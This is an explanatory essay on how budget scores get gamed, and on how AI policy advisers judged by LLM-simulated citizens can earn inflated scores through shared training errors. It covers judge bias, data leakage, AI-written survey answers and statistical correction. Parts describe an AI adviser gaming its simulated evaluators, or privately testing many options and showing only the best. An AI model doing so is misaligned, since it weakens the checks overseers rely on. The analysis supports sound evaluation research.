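The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves, and publishes about a thousand estimates a year. For most tax changes, the law requires it to use figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose models simulate how taxpayers would respond. The budget score is the difference between deficits under the bill and deficits in the current-law baseline:

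$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{10}\left(D_t^{\text{bill}} - D_t^{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

Here $D_t$ is the deficit in year $t$, so a negative score means a saving.

The budget office's estimates include changes in behaviour, such as how many more people would claim a benefit if Congress altered it. A conventional score holds the size of the economy fixed, while a "dynamic" analysis, which Congress sometimes requests, adds the effects of faster or slower growth.

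Assumptions about behaviour can determine whether a bill appears to cost money. Around 1990 the Treasury estimated that a proposed cut in capital gains tax would raise $12.5 billion from 1990 to 1995, while the Joint Committee estimated that it would lose $11.4 billion. Field (2004), in *Transparency in Revenue Estimating*, attributes most of the gap to relatively small differences in the behaviour each assumed.

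Drafters can do little about those assumptions, but they can use two conventions. Estimators usually stop counting after ten years, and they score a bill as written, without guessing how a later Congress might change it.

The scores are officially advisory, but Senate procedure gives them force. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, but a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority, within limits Congress sets beforehand. Under the Byrd rule, senators can object to parts of such a bill that don't change spending, revenue or the debt limit (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2015). They can also object if the bill would raise deficits after the period the budget plan covers, unless it offsets the cost. Overriding an objection takes 60 votes, so the score can determine whether a simple majority is enough.

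### Expiry dates

Congress can lower a tax cut's official cost by ending it early. In 2001 it passed large tax cuts through reconciliation, with a limit of about $1.35 trillion through 2011. The bill set all of them to end on 31 December 2010, which kept it within the limit and avoided adding to projected deficits in later years. Congress extended the cuts for two years in 2010, then made most of them permanent in January 2013.

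Congress also wrote the 2017 tax law to fit a budget limit. It allowed itself $1.5 trillion over ten years, and the Joint Committee on Taxation put the law's cost at about $1.46 trillion. The law cut the corporate tax rate permanently but ended most of the cuts for individuals after 2025. Republican leaders said openly that they expected a later Congress to renew the individual cuts.

Some temporary policies are meant to end, such as extra unemployment benefits in a recession. But when a bill's supporters intend to renew it, the estimators are scoring a policy that is shorter than the one they want. An expiry date can therefore make a score misleading even if the model is perfect, whereas the predictions of NAFTA's effects failed because the models were wrong about trade.

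### Taxes collected early

Savers with a traditional US retirement account usually pay tax when they take the money out. With a Roth account they pay before the money goes in, and later withdrawals are tax-free. A 2006 law let people with incomes above $100,000 convert traditional accounts into Roth accounts from 2010, paying the tax at that point. The Joint Committee estimated that this would raise $6.4 billion over ten years, which helped pay for extending lower tax rates on dividends and capital gains.

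Much of that money was tax that savers would otherwise have paid in retirement, after the ten years ended. The government also gave up its share of the accounts' future growth. Leonard Burman, an economist at the Tax Policy Center, argued at the time that the later losses would outweigh the early gain.

Moving a payment date by a couple of weeks can also help a bill fit its budget score. The 2001 tax law delayed a corporate tax payment from mid-September to 1 October, the first day of the next budget year. That moved about $33 billion from one year's accounts to the next without changing what companies owed.

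### Pension smoothing

Companies with traditional pension plans can deduct their contributions from taxable profit, so if Congress lets them contribute less now, they pay more tax. At the 35% corporate rate of the time, postponing a $100 contribution raised $35. The company still had to fund the pensions, so it would contribute the $100 later and pay $35 less tax then. If that happened after the tenth year, the score included only the gain. The Tax Policy Center calculates that pension smoothing raises nothing in the long run after allowing for interest, and adds that it could cost the government money if underfunded plans collapse.

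In the summer of 2014, the federal fund that pays for roads was running out of money. A House bill proposed to move about $9.8 billion into it from general taxation, and House budget rules counted the transfer as new spending. The Congressional Budget Office (2014) estimated that the rest of the bill would reduce deficits by $9.9 billion over ten years, almost exactly the amount needed to offset the transfer. GBH's *Congress Pulls a Smooth Maneuver to Make Highway Payments* (2014) reports that $6.4 billion of this came from pension smoothing, which used ten years of extra revenue to pay for about nine months of transport projects. The bill became law that August.

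Another 2014 bill, to extend unemployment benefits, shows the timing more clearly. *There They Go Again*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, gives the official estimates in billions of dollars, with savings as positive numbers.

| | 2014–2019 | 2020–2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | −9.7 | 0 | −9.7 |
| Pension smoothing | 18.9 | −12.9 | 6.1 |
| Customs fees | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
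| Pension insurance premiums | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Whole bill | 9.4 | −9.3 | 0.1 |

About two thirds of the early gain from smoothing would have disappeared by 2024, and the committee expected further losses after that. The bill never became law, but its sponsors had balanced its ten-year effect on the budget to within $100 million.

### Premiums before benefits

The CLASS Act, part of the 2010 health care law, created a voluntary insurance scheme for long-term care. Members had to pay premiums for at least five years before they could claim. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the scheme would reduce deficits by about $70 billion over 2010–2019, roughly half of the $143 billion it expected the whole health care package to save. It also warned that the scheme would add to deficits in later decades.

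A hypothetical scheme shows how legislation can be written to fit an official budget score. It collects $4 billion a year in premiums from the start and pays $6 billion a year in benefits from the sixth year.

| Years | Premiums ($bn) | Benefits ($bn) | Net saving ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| 1–20 | 80 | 90 | −10 |

With premiums of $p$ a year, benefits of $b$ and a delay of $d$ years, the total saving after $T$ years (once benefits have begun) is

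$$pT - b(T-d)$$

This reaches zero at $T = bd/(b-p)$, which is 15 years here, so a score will show a saving over a shorter period and a loss over a longer one. Even if the government earned 3% a year on the early premiums, the scheme would lose about $2.3 billion in today's money over 20 years.

### Two scores for the 2025 law

In 2025 the individual tax cuts of 2017 were about to expire. Republicans wanted to make most of them permanent through reconciliation, but measured against the usual baseline, this would have added to deficits far beyond the ten-year period. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee therefore had the bill scored against a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the tax cuts would continue. The Congressional Budget Office produced estimates using both baselines.

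| | Effect on deficits, current law | Effect on deficits, current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, late June | +$3.3 trillion | −$508 billion |
| Final law | +$3.4 trillion | −$366 billion |

Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reports the first pair of figures, and Accounting Today's *Trump tax law to add $3.4 trillion to US deficits, CBO says* reports the second. The two scores of the final law differ by about $3.8 trillion, although both describe the same taxes, spending and future debt. Changing the baseline shifts the scores of two rival bills by the same amount, so it can move a bill across a legal limit without changing how the bills rank. Senators upheld the new baseline in a party-line vote and passed the bill 51–50.

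Its defenders reasonably argue that current law is a poor forecast. The National Taxpayers Union's *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports*, written years before this dispute, points out that Congress typically extends expiring tax breaks. The usual baseline also treats some spending more generously. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *A Short Primer on the Congressional Budget Office*, it assumes that Congress will renew annual spending bills, with increases for inflation, and continue certain temporary programmes. Supporters of the 2025 law could fairly ask why expiring tax cuts should be different. White House officials also argued that economic growth would offset the cost, but that is an argument for dynamic analysis and has no bearing on the baseline.

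The critics' best argument is that the scoring method changed between the passage of the tax cuts and their extension. The official score in 2017 left out most of the cost after 2025 because the cuts were due to expire, and the current-policy score in 2025 left it out again because the cuts were already in effect. If Congress can do this routinely, it can pass a tax credit worth $50 billion a year for one year, then make it permanent the next year at no recorded cost. The credit would add about $500 billion to deficits over ten years, but the two scores would total $50 billion.

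The Senate also did not apply its reasoning to the bill's new tax breaks. Deductions for tips, overtime, car loan interest and older taxpayers end after 2028, and the score assumed they would. Making ten of the law's temporary provisions permanent would add a further $858 billion to deficits, according to the official estimate reported in American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*.

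A current-policy baseline could work if Congress used it from the start, so that the first score of a tax cut likely to be renewed included its full cost. The 2017 law would then have exceeded its $1.5 trillion limit. In January 2026 the Congressional Budget Office still described its baseline as following current law, so the same argument will probably recur when the deductions are due to expire.

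### The British welfare cuts of 2025

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes forecasts that show whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules. Early in 2025, a weaker forecast left the government on course to miss its target of paying for day-to-day spending out of revenue by 2029–30. On 18 March, ministers announced cuts to disability and health benefits that they said would save more than £5 billion in 2029–30.

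The OBR estimated the saving at £3.4 billion. The Treasury then trimmed a planned increase in the basic rate of universal credit, the main working-age benefit, and froze its reduced health payment for new claimants. On 26 March the OBR estimated that the revised package would save £4.8 billion. Together with other measures, the package gave the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, a margin of £9.9 billion against her target, the same as the previous October.

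More than 120 Labour MPs then backed an attempt to block the bill. The government first promised to protect existing claimants, then on 1 July, hours into the debate, removed the tighter rules for disability payments. The Institute for Fiscal Studies said the remaining measures would save nothing in 2029–30.

The OBR costs policies as the government announces them, just as US estimators score a bill as written. Neither accounts for the chance that legislators will reject the policy or later reverse it. Someone using the OBR's score to judge the chancellor's advice would have credited her with £4.8 billion that the government never saved.

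### Redesign and gaming

Lawmakers can reasonably change a bill because of an estimate. The Congressional Budget Office gives committee staff confidential early figures so that they can compare options and revise their plans. For example, the office might find that cutting fees would lead doctors to schedule more appointments, which would wipe out most of the saving. A committee that then switched to paying doctors per patient would get a better score and probably a better policy.

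In the notation used earlier, a simulated value $S$ is the real value $V$ plus an error $e$. Good redesign raises $S$ by raising $V$, while gaming raises only $e$. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the improvement lasts over a longer period or under a more realistic assumption about renewal. The improvement from pension smoothing disappears over a longer period, and the improvement from the 2017 expiry dates disappears once estimators assume renewal.

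The second round of British cuts really would have left poorer claimants with less money, so it was not gaming in this sense. But the Treasury chose those cuts within days to reach a particular number, when the OBR regarded the costing as very uncertain. Choosing cuts this way can produce a badly designed benefit even if the score is accurate.

Legislators trying to fit a budget score may also drop good policies. Sarin's main complaint is that the usual ten-year estimates include the cost of helping children but not the taxes they pay as adults. Estimators put the federal cost of a universal preschool plan at $109 billion over a decade. If preschool raised children's later earnings, that figure would reflect hardly any of the benefit, so a committee trying to improve its score would have good reason to cut the plan. Sarin argues that this biases budgeting against progressive policies in particular,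 though it would affect any investment that takes decades to produce returns, such as basic research.

### What the countermeasures have achieved

Long-run tests have the clearest record, but their results are mixed. The CLASS Act required premiums for its long-term care insurance scheme to cover the scheme's costs for 75 years. In October 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, announced that she could not find a workable way to meet this requirement, and Congress repealed the scheme in January 2013, before anyone had joined. The test prevented the later losses, but the $70 billion in projected savings had already improved the health care law's score.

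The Byrd rule did less to restrain the tax cuts. It led Congress to put expiry dates on the 2001 and 2017 cuts, but Congress later made most of those cuts permanent. The rule still had some effect, because the expiry dates forced another vote each time, and in 2013 Congress let the top income tax rate rise again.

Scorekeeping rules can close a particular loophole. In early 2014 some members of Congress wanted to pay for new spending by capping war costs. Roll Call's *For Budgeting Tough Accounting for Gimmicks* (2014) reports that war spending had already fallen from $187 billion in 2008 to an estimated $92 billion, so members could have used a cap to claim savings that were happening anyway. The budget office said it would not count a cap as paying for increases in programmes such as unemployment benefits. But drafters can look for another loophole. A House rule counted transfers to the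 highway fund as new spending, so sponsors had to find matching savings and used pension smoothing to produce them.

Alternative baselines give voters and legislators more information. Anyone following the 2025 debate could see both scores, as well as the extra cost of making temporary measures permanent. The extra information did not stop the bill, and it let each side quote the number it preferred.

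Field found that officials kept the model secret to protect estimators from political pressure, and that the Treasury worried about one-sided criticism from people who disliked an estimate. Secrecy might also make the model harder to exploit, but officials haven't given that as their main reason. It doesn't stop anyone from testing a bill repeatedly. The Congressional Budget Office answers thousands of requests for help each year, many of them for preliminary estimates. The Joint Committee on Taxation keeps its replies confidential unless the member who asked publishes them. A member can therefore try several versions of a tax break and release only the best score. An AI adviser that tests many options in private creates the same problem.

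Outsiders can imitate the official models fairly well. The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* sets two public models' estimates of revenue lost in 2026 beside those of the Joint Committee on Taxation.

| | Joint Committee | Budget Lab at Yale | Policy Simulation Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child tax credit | 128.4 | 135.9 | 142.5 |
| Lower rates on capital gains and dividends | 252.3 | 291.2 | 290.0 |

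These models are close enough to the official ones that a lobbyist can use them to compare hundreds of versions of a tax credit before asking for an official score, but they can't predict that score exactly.

In the United States, budget scoring is becoming more open. Liberty Lens Econ's *A Good Start* notes that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published the code of only six models in its first five years on the software-sharing site GitHub. The CBO (2026) promises more code and documentation in its transparency plans for the year, and it has already published a paper on how it estimated the 2025 law's effects on the economy. A proposed law, the CBO Show Your Work Act, would require it to publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce each estimate.

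There is little direct evidence on whether publishing models leads to more gaming. Drafters could use the techniques described here without seeing the estimators' code, because they needed to know only the ten-year limit and the rule that estimators take a bill as written. Open models would mainly help critics, who could extend a bill's estimate to 20 or 30 years. Critics still would not know how many versions a committee had tried before the final one. Congress could require the estimators to publish that number with each final score, but it would have to relax the confidentiality that committees rely on when they draft bills.

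## When the adviser and the simulated population share training data

An AI adviser can get a good score from simulated citizens without learning anything about them, if both are language models trained on much of the same text. Drafters who want a good budget score, by contrast, have to learn the estimators' rules and write around them. Suppose the shared text makes people seem more willing to pay taxes for healthcare than they are, an error Peng and colleagues found in their digital twins. The adviser will tend to recommend a tax-funded health plan, and the simulated citizens will tend to approve of it. This is circular validation, because the simulator shares the adviser's errors and its agreement therefore adds little evidence.

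The evidence for trusting a simulator can be circular too. Researchers may have tested it on experiments whose results were in its training data, or compared it with survey answers that other language models wrote.

### How much of the adviser's error a simulator repeats

A simulator that shares training data with an adviser repeats part of the adviser's overestimate, just as a second simulator repeats part of the first one's. Suppose the adviser's and the simulator's errors average zero, have the same standard deviation and follow bell curves, with a correlation of $c$. If the adviser overrates an option by $x$, the simulator overrates it by $cx$ on average.

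An adviser that picks the best-looking of ten equally good options overrates its pick by an average of $1.54s$, because of the optimizer's curse.

| Correlation $c$ | Simulator's average overestimate of the pick | Independent estimates the pair is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | $0.31s$ | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | $0.92s$ | 1.25 |
| 1 | $1.54s$ | 1.00 |

The last column is $2/(1+c)$, the number of independent estimates whose average would be as accurate as the average of these two. With a correlation of 0.6, the simulator would also score the adviser's pick above a randomly chosen, equally good rival nearly 80% of the time, compared with half the time for an independent simulator.

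### Measurements of shared error

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of 15 models in that test was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a wrong answer can also be tempting to people who have never seen the training data.

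Other tasks give a direct estimate of $c$. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates from 15 models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and checked their choices against trusted labels.

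| Task | Models | Average correlation between two models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rating CVs | 20 from five companies | about 0.65 |
| Rough numerical estimates | 15 small models | 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the method |
| Forecasting events | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 |
| Choosing the better answer | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
| Choosing the better answer | Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 |

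Several of these figures are probably too high. Each error is a model's answer minus the same human rating or outcome, so any noise in that yardstick enters both errors. If the noise has variance $h^2$ and is unrelated to the models' own errors, the measured correlation is

$$\frac{c\,s^2 + h^2}{s^2 + h^2}$$

If the human ratings of CVs were as noisy as the models' own, a measured 0.65 would mean a true correlation of only 0.3. The forecasting figure has a similar problem, because two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, without sharing any mistaken belief.

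The numerical estimates are better evidence because they can be checked against factual answers. An audit flagged 5.5% of those answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference. The random variation was almost unrelated across runs, so averaging more runs would remove it but not the shared error.

More capable models seem to share more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. The table shows the same pattern in 2026 models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent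 judges would. Better models should therefore give better advice and produce better simulations, but the advice and the simulations should each become less useful for catching the other's remaining mistakes.

None of these tasks is policy advice, so 0.6 is a plausible value of $c$ for two capable models rather than a measured one.

### Judges that resemble the model they judge

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, from their own knowledge, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Their actual scores on multiple-choice versions of the questions were 41% and 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks than accuracy justified to models whose mistakes were similar to their own.

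Kim and colleagues explain how this happens without favouritism. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when its own answer would have been the same. It also marks a right answer as wrong when it is mistaken, so it underrates models more accurate than itself. A simulated population could do the same to advice. If the simulated citizens wrongly expect people to ignore a new bus route, an adviser who correctly expects people to use it will lose marks.

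A model's preference for its own work seems to be a smaller problem, at least in Żatuchin's re-analysis. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that chatbots associated their own names with good words, but GPT-4o did not when researchers used its API. An analyst can remove the adviser's name from a proposal, but this doesn't remove beliefs the two models share.

Shared training may also narrow the range of options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to many models. Different models' answers were on average 71% to 82% similar in meaning, by a standard measure. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same prompt look similar on this measure even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% scored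 above 0.8, the level taken as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so the objection accounts for only part of the effect.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. There was no matched group of people for comparison, so it is unclear how unusual that is. If policy ideas cluster in the same way, an adviser could leave out a good option and the simulated citizens would be unlikely to suggest it.

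### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have scored a language model's policy advice using citizens simulated by models from the same family and from other families, then checked those scores against real people. That experiment would show directly how much sharing the simulator's errors raises an adviser's score.

The closest test concerns chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four assistants and rank them, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person. The simulated users' overall preferences correlated at 0.98 with those of the real users and put the assistants in the same order, though a high correlation is less impressive with only four assistants. When GPT-4o instead read the real conversations and ranked the assistants, it reversed the top two, which people had also found hard to separate.

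GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. It identified a person's favourite assistant 32% of the time after its own conversations and 40% after reading the real ones, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. All four assistants were versions of Meta's Llama, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o would have favoured a related model.

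Studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, come nearer to that question. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o completed slightly more tasks when GPT-4o also played the user than when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. But replacing one Claude model with another changed the success rate by nearly 9 points, so the small advantage may not come from using the same model in both roles. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent scored from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two agents, each with a different simulated user. After four rounds, each agent did better with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but both gaps were within the noise and each agent was trained only once.

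People are already building tools with this weakness. *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026) describes a public system in which simulated residents react to a policy, the system writes a report, and the findings are used to revise the policy for another round. Any language model can simulate the residents. If the same model also revises the policy, each round can move the policy closer to what that model predicts people will like, and real residents may see only the final version.

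### Experiments the simulator has already read about

A language model can appear to predict an experiment because its training data included the published result. Suppose a model is tested on 100 experiments, and its training data included the results of 60. If it gets the direction of the effect right in 95% of those 60 and in 60% of the other 40, its overall score is 81%. A government considering a new policy should expect 60% accuracy, because the policy's result has not been published yet.

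The adviser and the simulated population may have been trained on the same papers. The adviser might recommend a reminder letter because a well-known study found that reminders work, and the simulated citizens might respond as the people in that study did. If the study was wrong, the simulation will still support the advice.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can't generalise from a simulator's accuracy on known experiments unless they rule out this kind of leakage. Few researchers try to rule it out. In a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants, only one compared a model's predictions for new experiments with people's predictions.

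Researchers can test a model on experiments that became public after its training cutoff. Ashokkumar and colleagues did this and found that GPT-4's predictions still correlated with the results. This is probably the best check, but a new experiment often repeats an old idea, and its authors may have posted a plan or a draft years earlier. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested models on unseen survey questions in Mandarin. The models matched people's exact answers 52% of the time, 6 percentage points less than a conventional statistical model trained on the same population.

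Another check is to alter a known experiment, for example by changing the sums of money or reversing a message. A model that has only memorised the original will repeat the old result. Li and Ji's reversed climate messages generally moved simulated attitudes in the new direction, which is hard to explain by memorisation of the original effects. However, researchers must also run the altered version on people to learn whether the new prediction is right. Hullman and colleagues describe a design in which researchers list every variation of a game, changing features such as the number of players and the starting sums, and collect human data for a random sample of them. Researchers then use part of the sample to choose prompts and the rest to test the model, which gives a fair estimate of accuracy even if the model has memorised a few variations. The estimate applies only to the listed variations.

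Recall probes test whether a model can state a study's result or continue its questionnaire word for word from the opening. A correct answer shows that the model can recall the study, but not that the simulation drew on it. The models in the Korean reactor study, for example, could recall the real panel's recommendation but did not reproduce it in the simulation. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the study had no influence, because a model may have absorbed a finding without being able to cite it.

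Spiro used a cruder check, flagging any question that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. This removed 27% of the questions and left the correlation between the models' errors almost unchanged, at 0.78. The check can't distinguish a leaked answer from an easy question, and human forecasters also did somewhat worse on the questions that remained.

Even a model that hasn't memorized any particular result may have learned that published treatments usually work. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 studies in which language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Simulated answers that vary too little would produce the same pattern, so the cause isn't clear. Either way, such a simulator would give good scores to a lot of advice that has no effect.

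### AI-written answers in human surveys

Comparing a simulator with survey respondents works only if the respondents are real people. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy says surveys that anyone can join are the most vulnerable to bots. Someone with five bot accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, could make $30,000 a month. Pew recruits its panel by post from randomly chosen addresses, and members take fewer than two surveys a month for about $11 each, so cheating with AI would earn a member only about $22 a month.

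These are hypothetical earnings and don't show how many survey answers AI writes. They also concern organised fraud, whereas a panel member might paste a question into a chatbot just to save effort, and low pay does not prevent that. Among Kirk and colleagues' participants, who were originally recruited through an online research platform, the share using language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% by September 2025. The figures don't measure how many participants used the models to answer surveys.

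The effect on validation is easy to calculate if the AI-written answers resemble the simulator's. Let $m$ be their share of the supposedly human sample. The gap that researchers measure between simulator and sample is then

$$(1-m) \times \text{true gap}$$

Suppose 40% of real people support a road toll and the simulator predicts 60%. If a fifth of the answers to a survey come from similar models, the survey will show 44% support, and the simulator's error will look like 16 points instead of 20. Training the next model on that survey would pass the mistake on.

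Bogus survey answers can also make a simulator look worse than it is. Kennedy notes that people who rush through surveys for money tend to answer "yes" or "approve" to everything, a pattern that a careful simulation would not reproduce.

Using older surveys avoids most AI-written answers, but a model is more likely to have seen those surveys in training. The safest data are therefore new and come from people the researchers recruited themselves.

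### Other models, written rules and new human data

The simplest remedy is to use a simulator from a different developer than the adviser's, but this probably helps only a little. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. In the test of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to its hypothesis, an auditor from another family did not share fewer errors with the original judge. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models from the same company, but the increase was small compared with the overlap between unrelated models.

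Adding more models has the same limit. The number of independent judges that $n$ judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

which gives 1.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts its panel of nine at 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

Pairing strong models with weak ones reduced the overlap much more. Errors by leading models and small open ones had a correlation of 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. On the main test, a vote of all 11 models was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than a vote of the three best (93.3%). A weak simulator might catch some advice that a strong one wrongly approves, but it would also reject more good advice.

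A rule-based simulator, such as the Bank of England's housing model, doesn't inherit a language model's assumptions about the public, so its errors should be less correlated with an AI adviser's, although nobody appears to have measured this. The modeller can easily lose this independence by taking a parameter from the same literature the adviser learned from, or by asking a language model to write the rules. Changing the method doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, repeated many of the language models' errors when marking work.

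New answers from people address all three kinds of circularity, provided researchers collect them after the model's training and know that people wrote them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes the models share. A government could describe the recommended option to 400 randomly chosen people and its closest rival to another 400, then ask each group whether they support it. The difference in support would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to expose a large simulated lead that doesn't exist. The same answers can help correct the rest of the simulation statistically, but they would measure people's opinions and wouldn't show what people would do.

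## Correcting simulated results with limited human data

Analysts can use a few hundred real answers to estimate a simulator's average error on an option, then subtract that error from the simulated result. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration, although it corrects the simulator's output without changing its parameters. They contrast it with the more common "heuristic" approach, in which researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in some studies and then treat the two as interchangeable in others.

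### Why resemblance is not enough

A simulator whose errors partly cancel in the total can still get the difference between two groups wrong, as Pew's twins did with Democrats and Republicans. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration of the effect of such errors. A model's labels were 90% accurate, but the estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

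To replace people with a model safely, a researcher would have to show that the model had not seen the study in training and that its errors left every average in the analysis unchanged. A researcher who could show the second would have little need for the simulation. Hullman and colleagues therefore think that a resemblance between simulated and human responses justifies exploratory work, such as choosing which ideas to test on people. They want claims about the size of an effect to rest on results corrected with human data.

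### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose a city wants to know what share of its residents support a road toll.

1. It simulates 10,000 residents whose profiles match the city's population, and 62% of them support the toll.
2. It surveys 400 randomly chosen real residents, and 45% support it.
3. It simulates those same 400 people from their profiles, and 60% of the simulated versions support it.
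4. The simulator was 15 points too high for these 400 people, so the city subtracts 15 from 62 and gets 47%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. If $y_i$ is a real answer, $f(x_i)$ the simulated answer of the same person, and $f(\tilde x_j)$ the answer of someone who was only simulated, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i - f(x_i)\big]$$

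*PPI++* (2023) added a weight $\lambda$, which turns the formula into

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

where $\bar y_n$ is the real average, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the simulated averages for the 10,000 and the 400. The simulator's 15-point error raises both simulated averages, so it cancels. What remains is the 2-point difference between them, which suggests that the 400 people in the survey happened to be slightly less keen on the toll than the city as a whole. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is 47%, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the survey's own 45%.

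Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much the simulation helps. With the best weight and many more simulated people than real ones, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1 - r^2)$$

where $\sigma_y^2/n$ is the variance of the survey alone and $r$ is the correlation between people's real answers and their simulated ones. A survey of $n$ people is then as precise as an ordinary survey of $n/(1-r^2)$.

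| Correlation $r$ | 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The Columbia digital twins, each built from 500 answers by one person, had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's answers. On a typical question, using them would therefore be equivalent to adding four people to every hundred human respondents.

The weight matters when the correlation is low. If simulated answers vary as much as real ones and $r$ is 0.2, subtracting the full error ($\lambda = 1$) makes an estimate from 100 people about as precise as one from 62 people without the simulation. The best weight avoids this loss in large samples, but in small ones the same few answers must be used to estimate both the weight and the correction. For answers that follow a bell curve, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives $|r| > 1/\sqrt{n-2}$ as the condition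 for any gain in precision. At a correlation of 0.2, the city would need more than 27 people for the simulation to help.

### The gains so far

Actual gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, about what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.34.

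*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on two surveys about nutrition, politics and economics. Simulation alone had a bias of 24% to 86%, and the correction reduced this to below 5%. A random survey of people has no such bias to begin with, so the benefit of adding simulated answers was greater precision, equivalent to enlarging the human sample by up to 14%. The study also found that researchers with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for the correction and few for fine-tuning the model.

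Researchers can get more from the same number of human answers by asking more people the questions on which the model is hardest to correct. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports efficiency gains of 14.5% and 17.1% on two surveys, compared with spreading the same number of human answers evenly and using no model. Those gains assume that researchers know in advance how hard the model is to correct on each question. They can partly predict this from the question itself, with a rank correlation of 0.73 in one survey and 0.48 in the other.

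Better models should increase the gains, but only up to a point, because people give different answers to the same question on different days. Hullman and colleagues also point out that by the time researchers have enough human answers to estimate the error reliably, those answers may be enough on their own.

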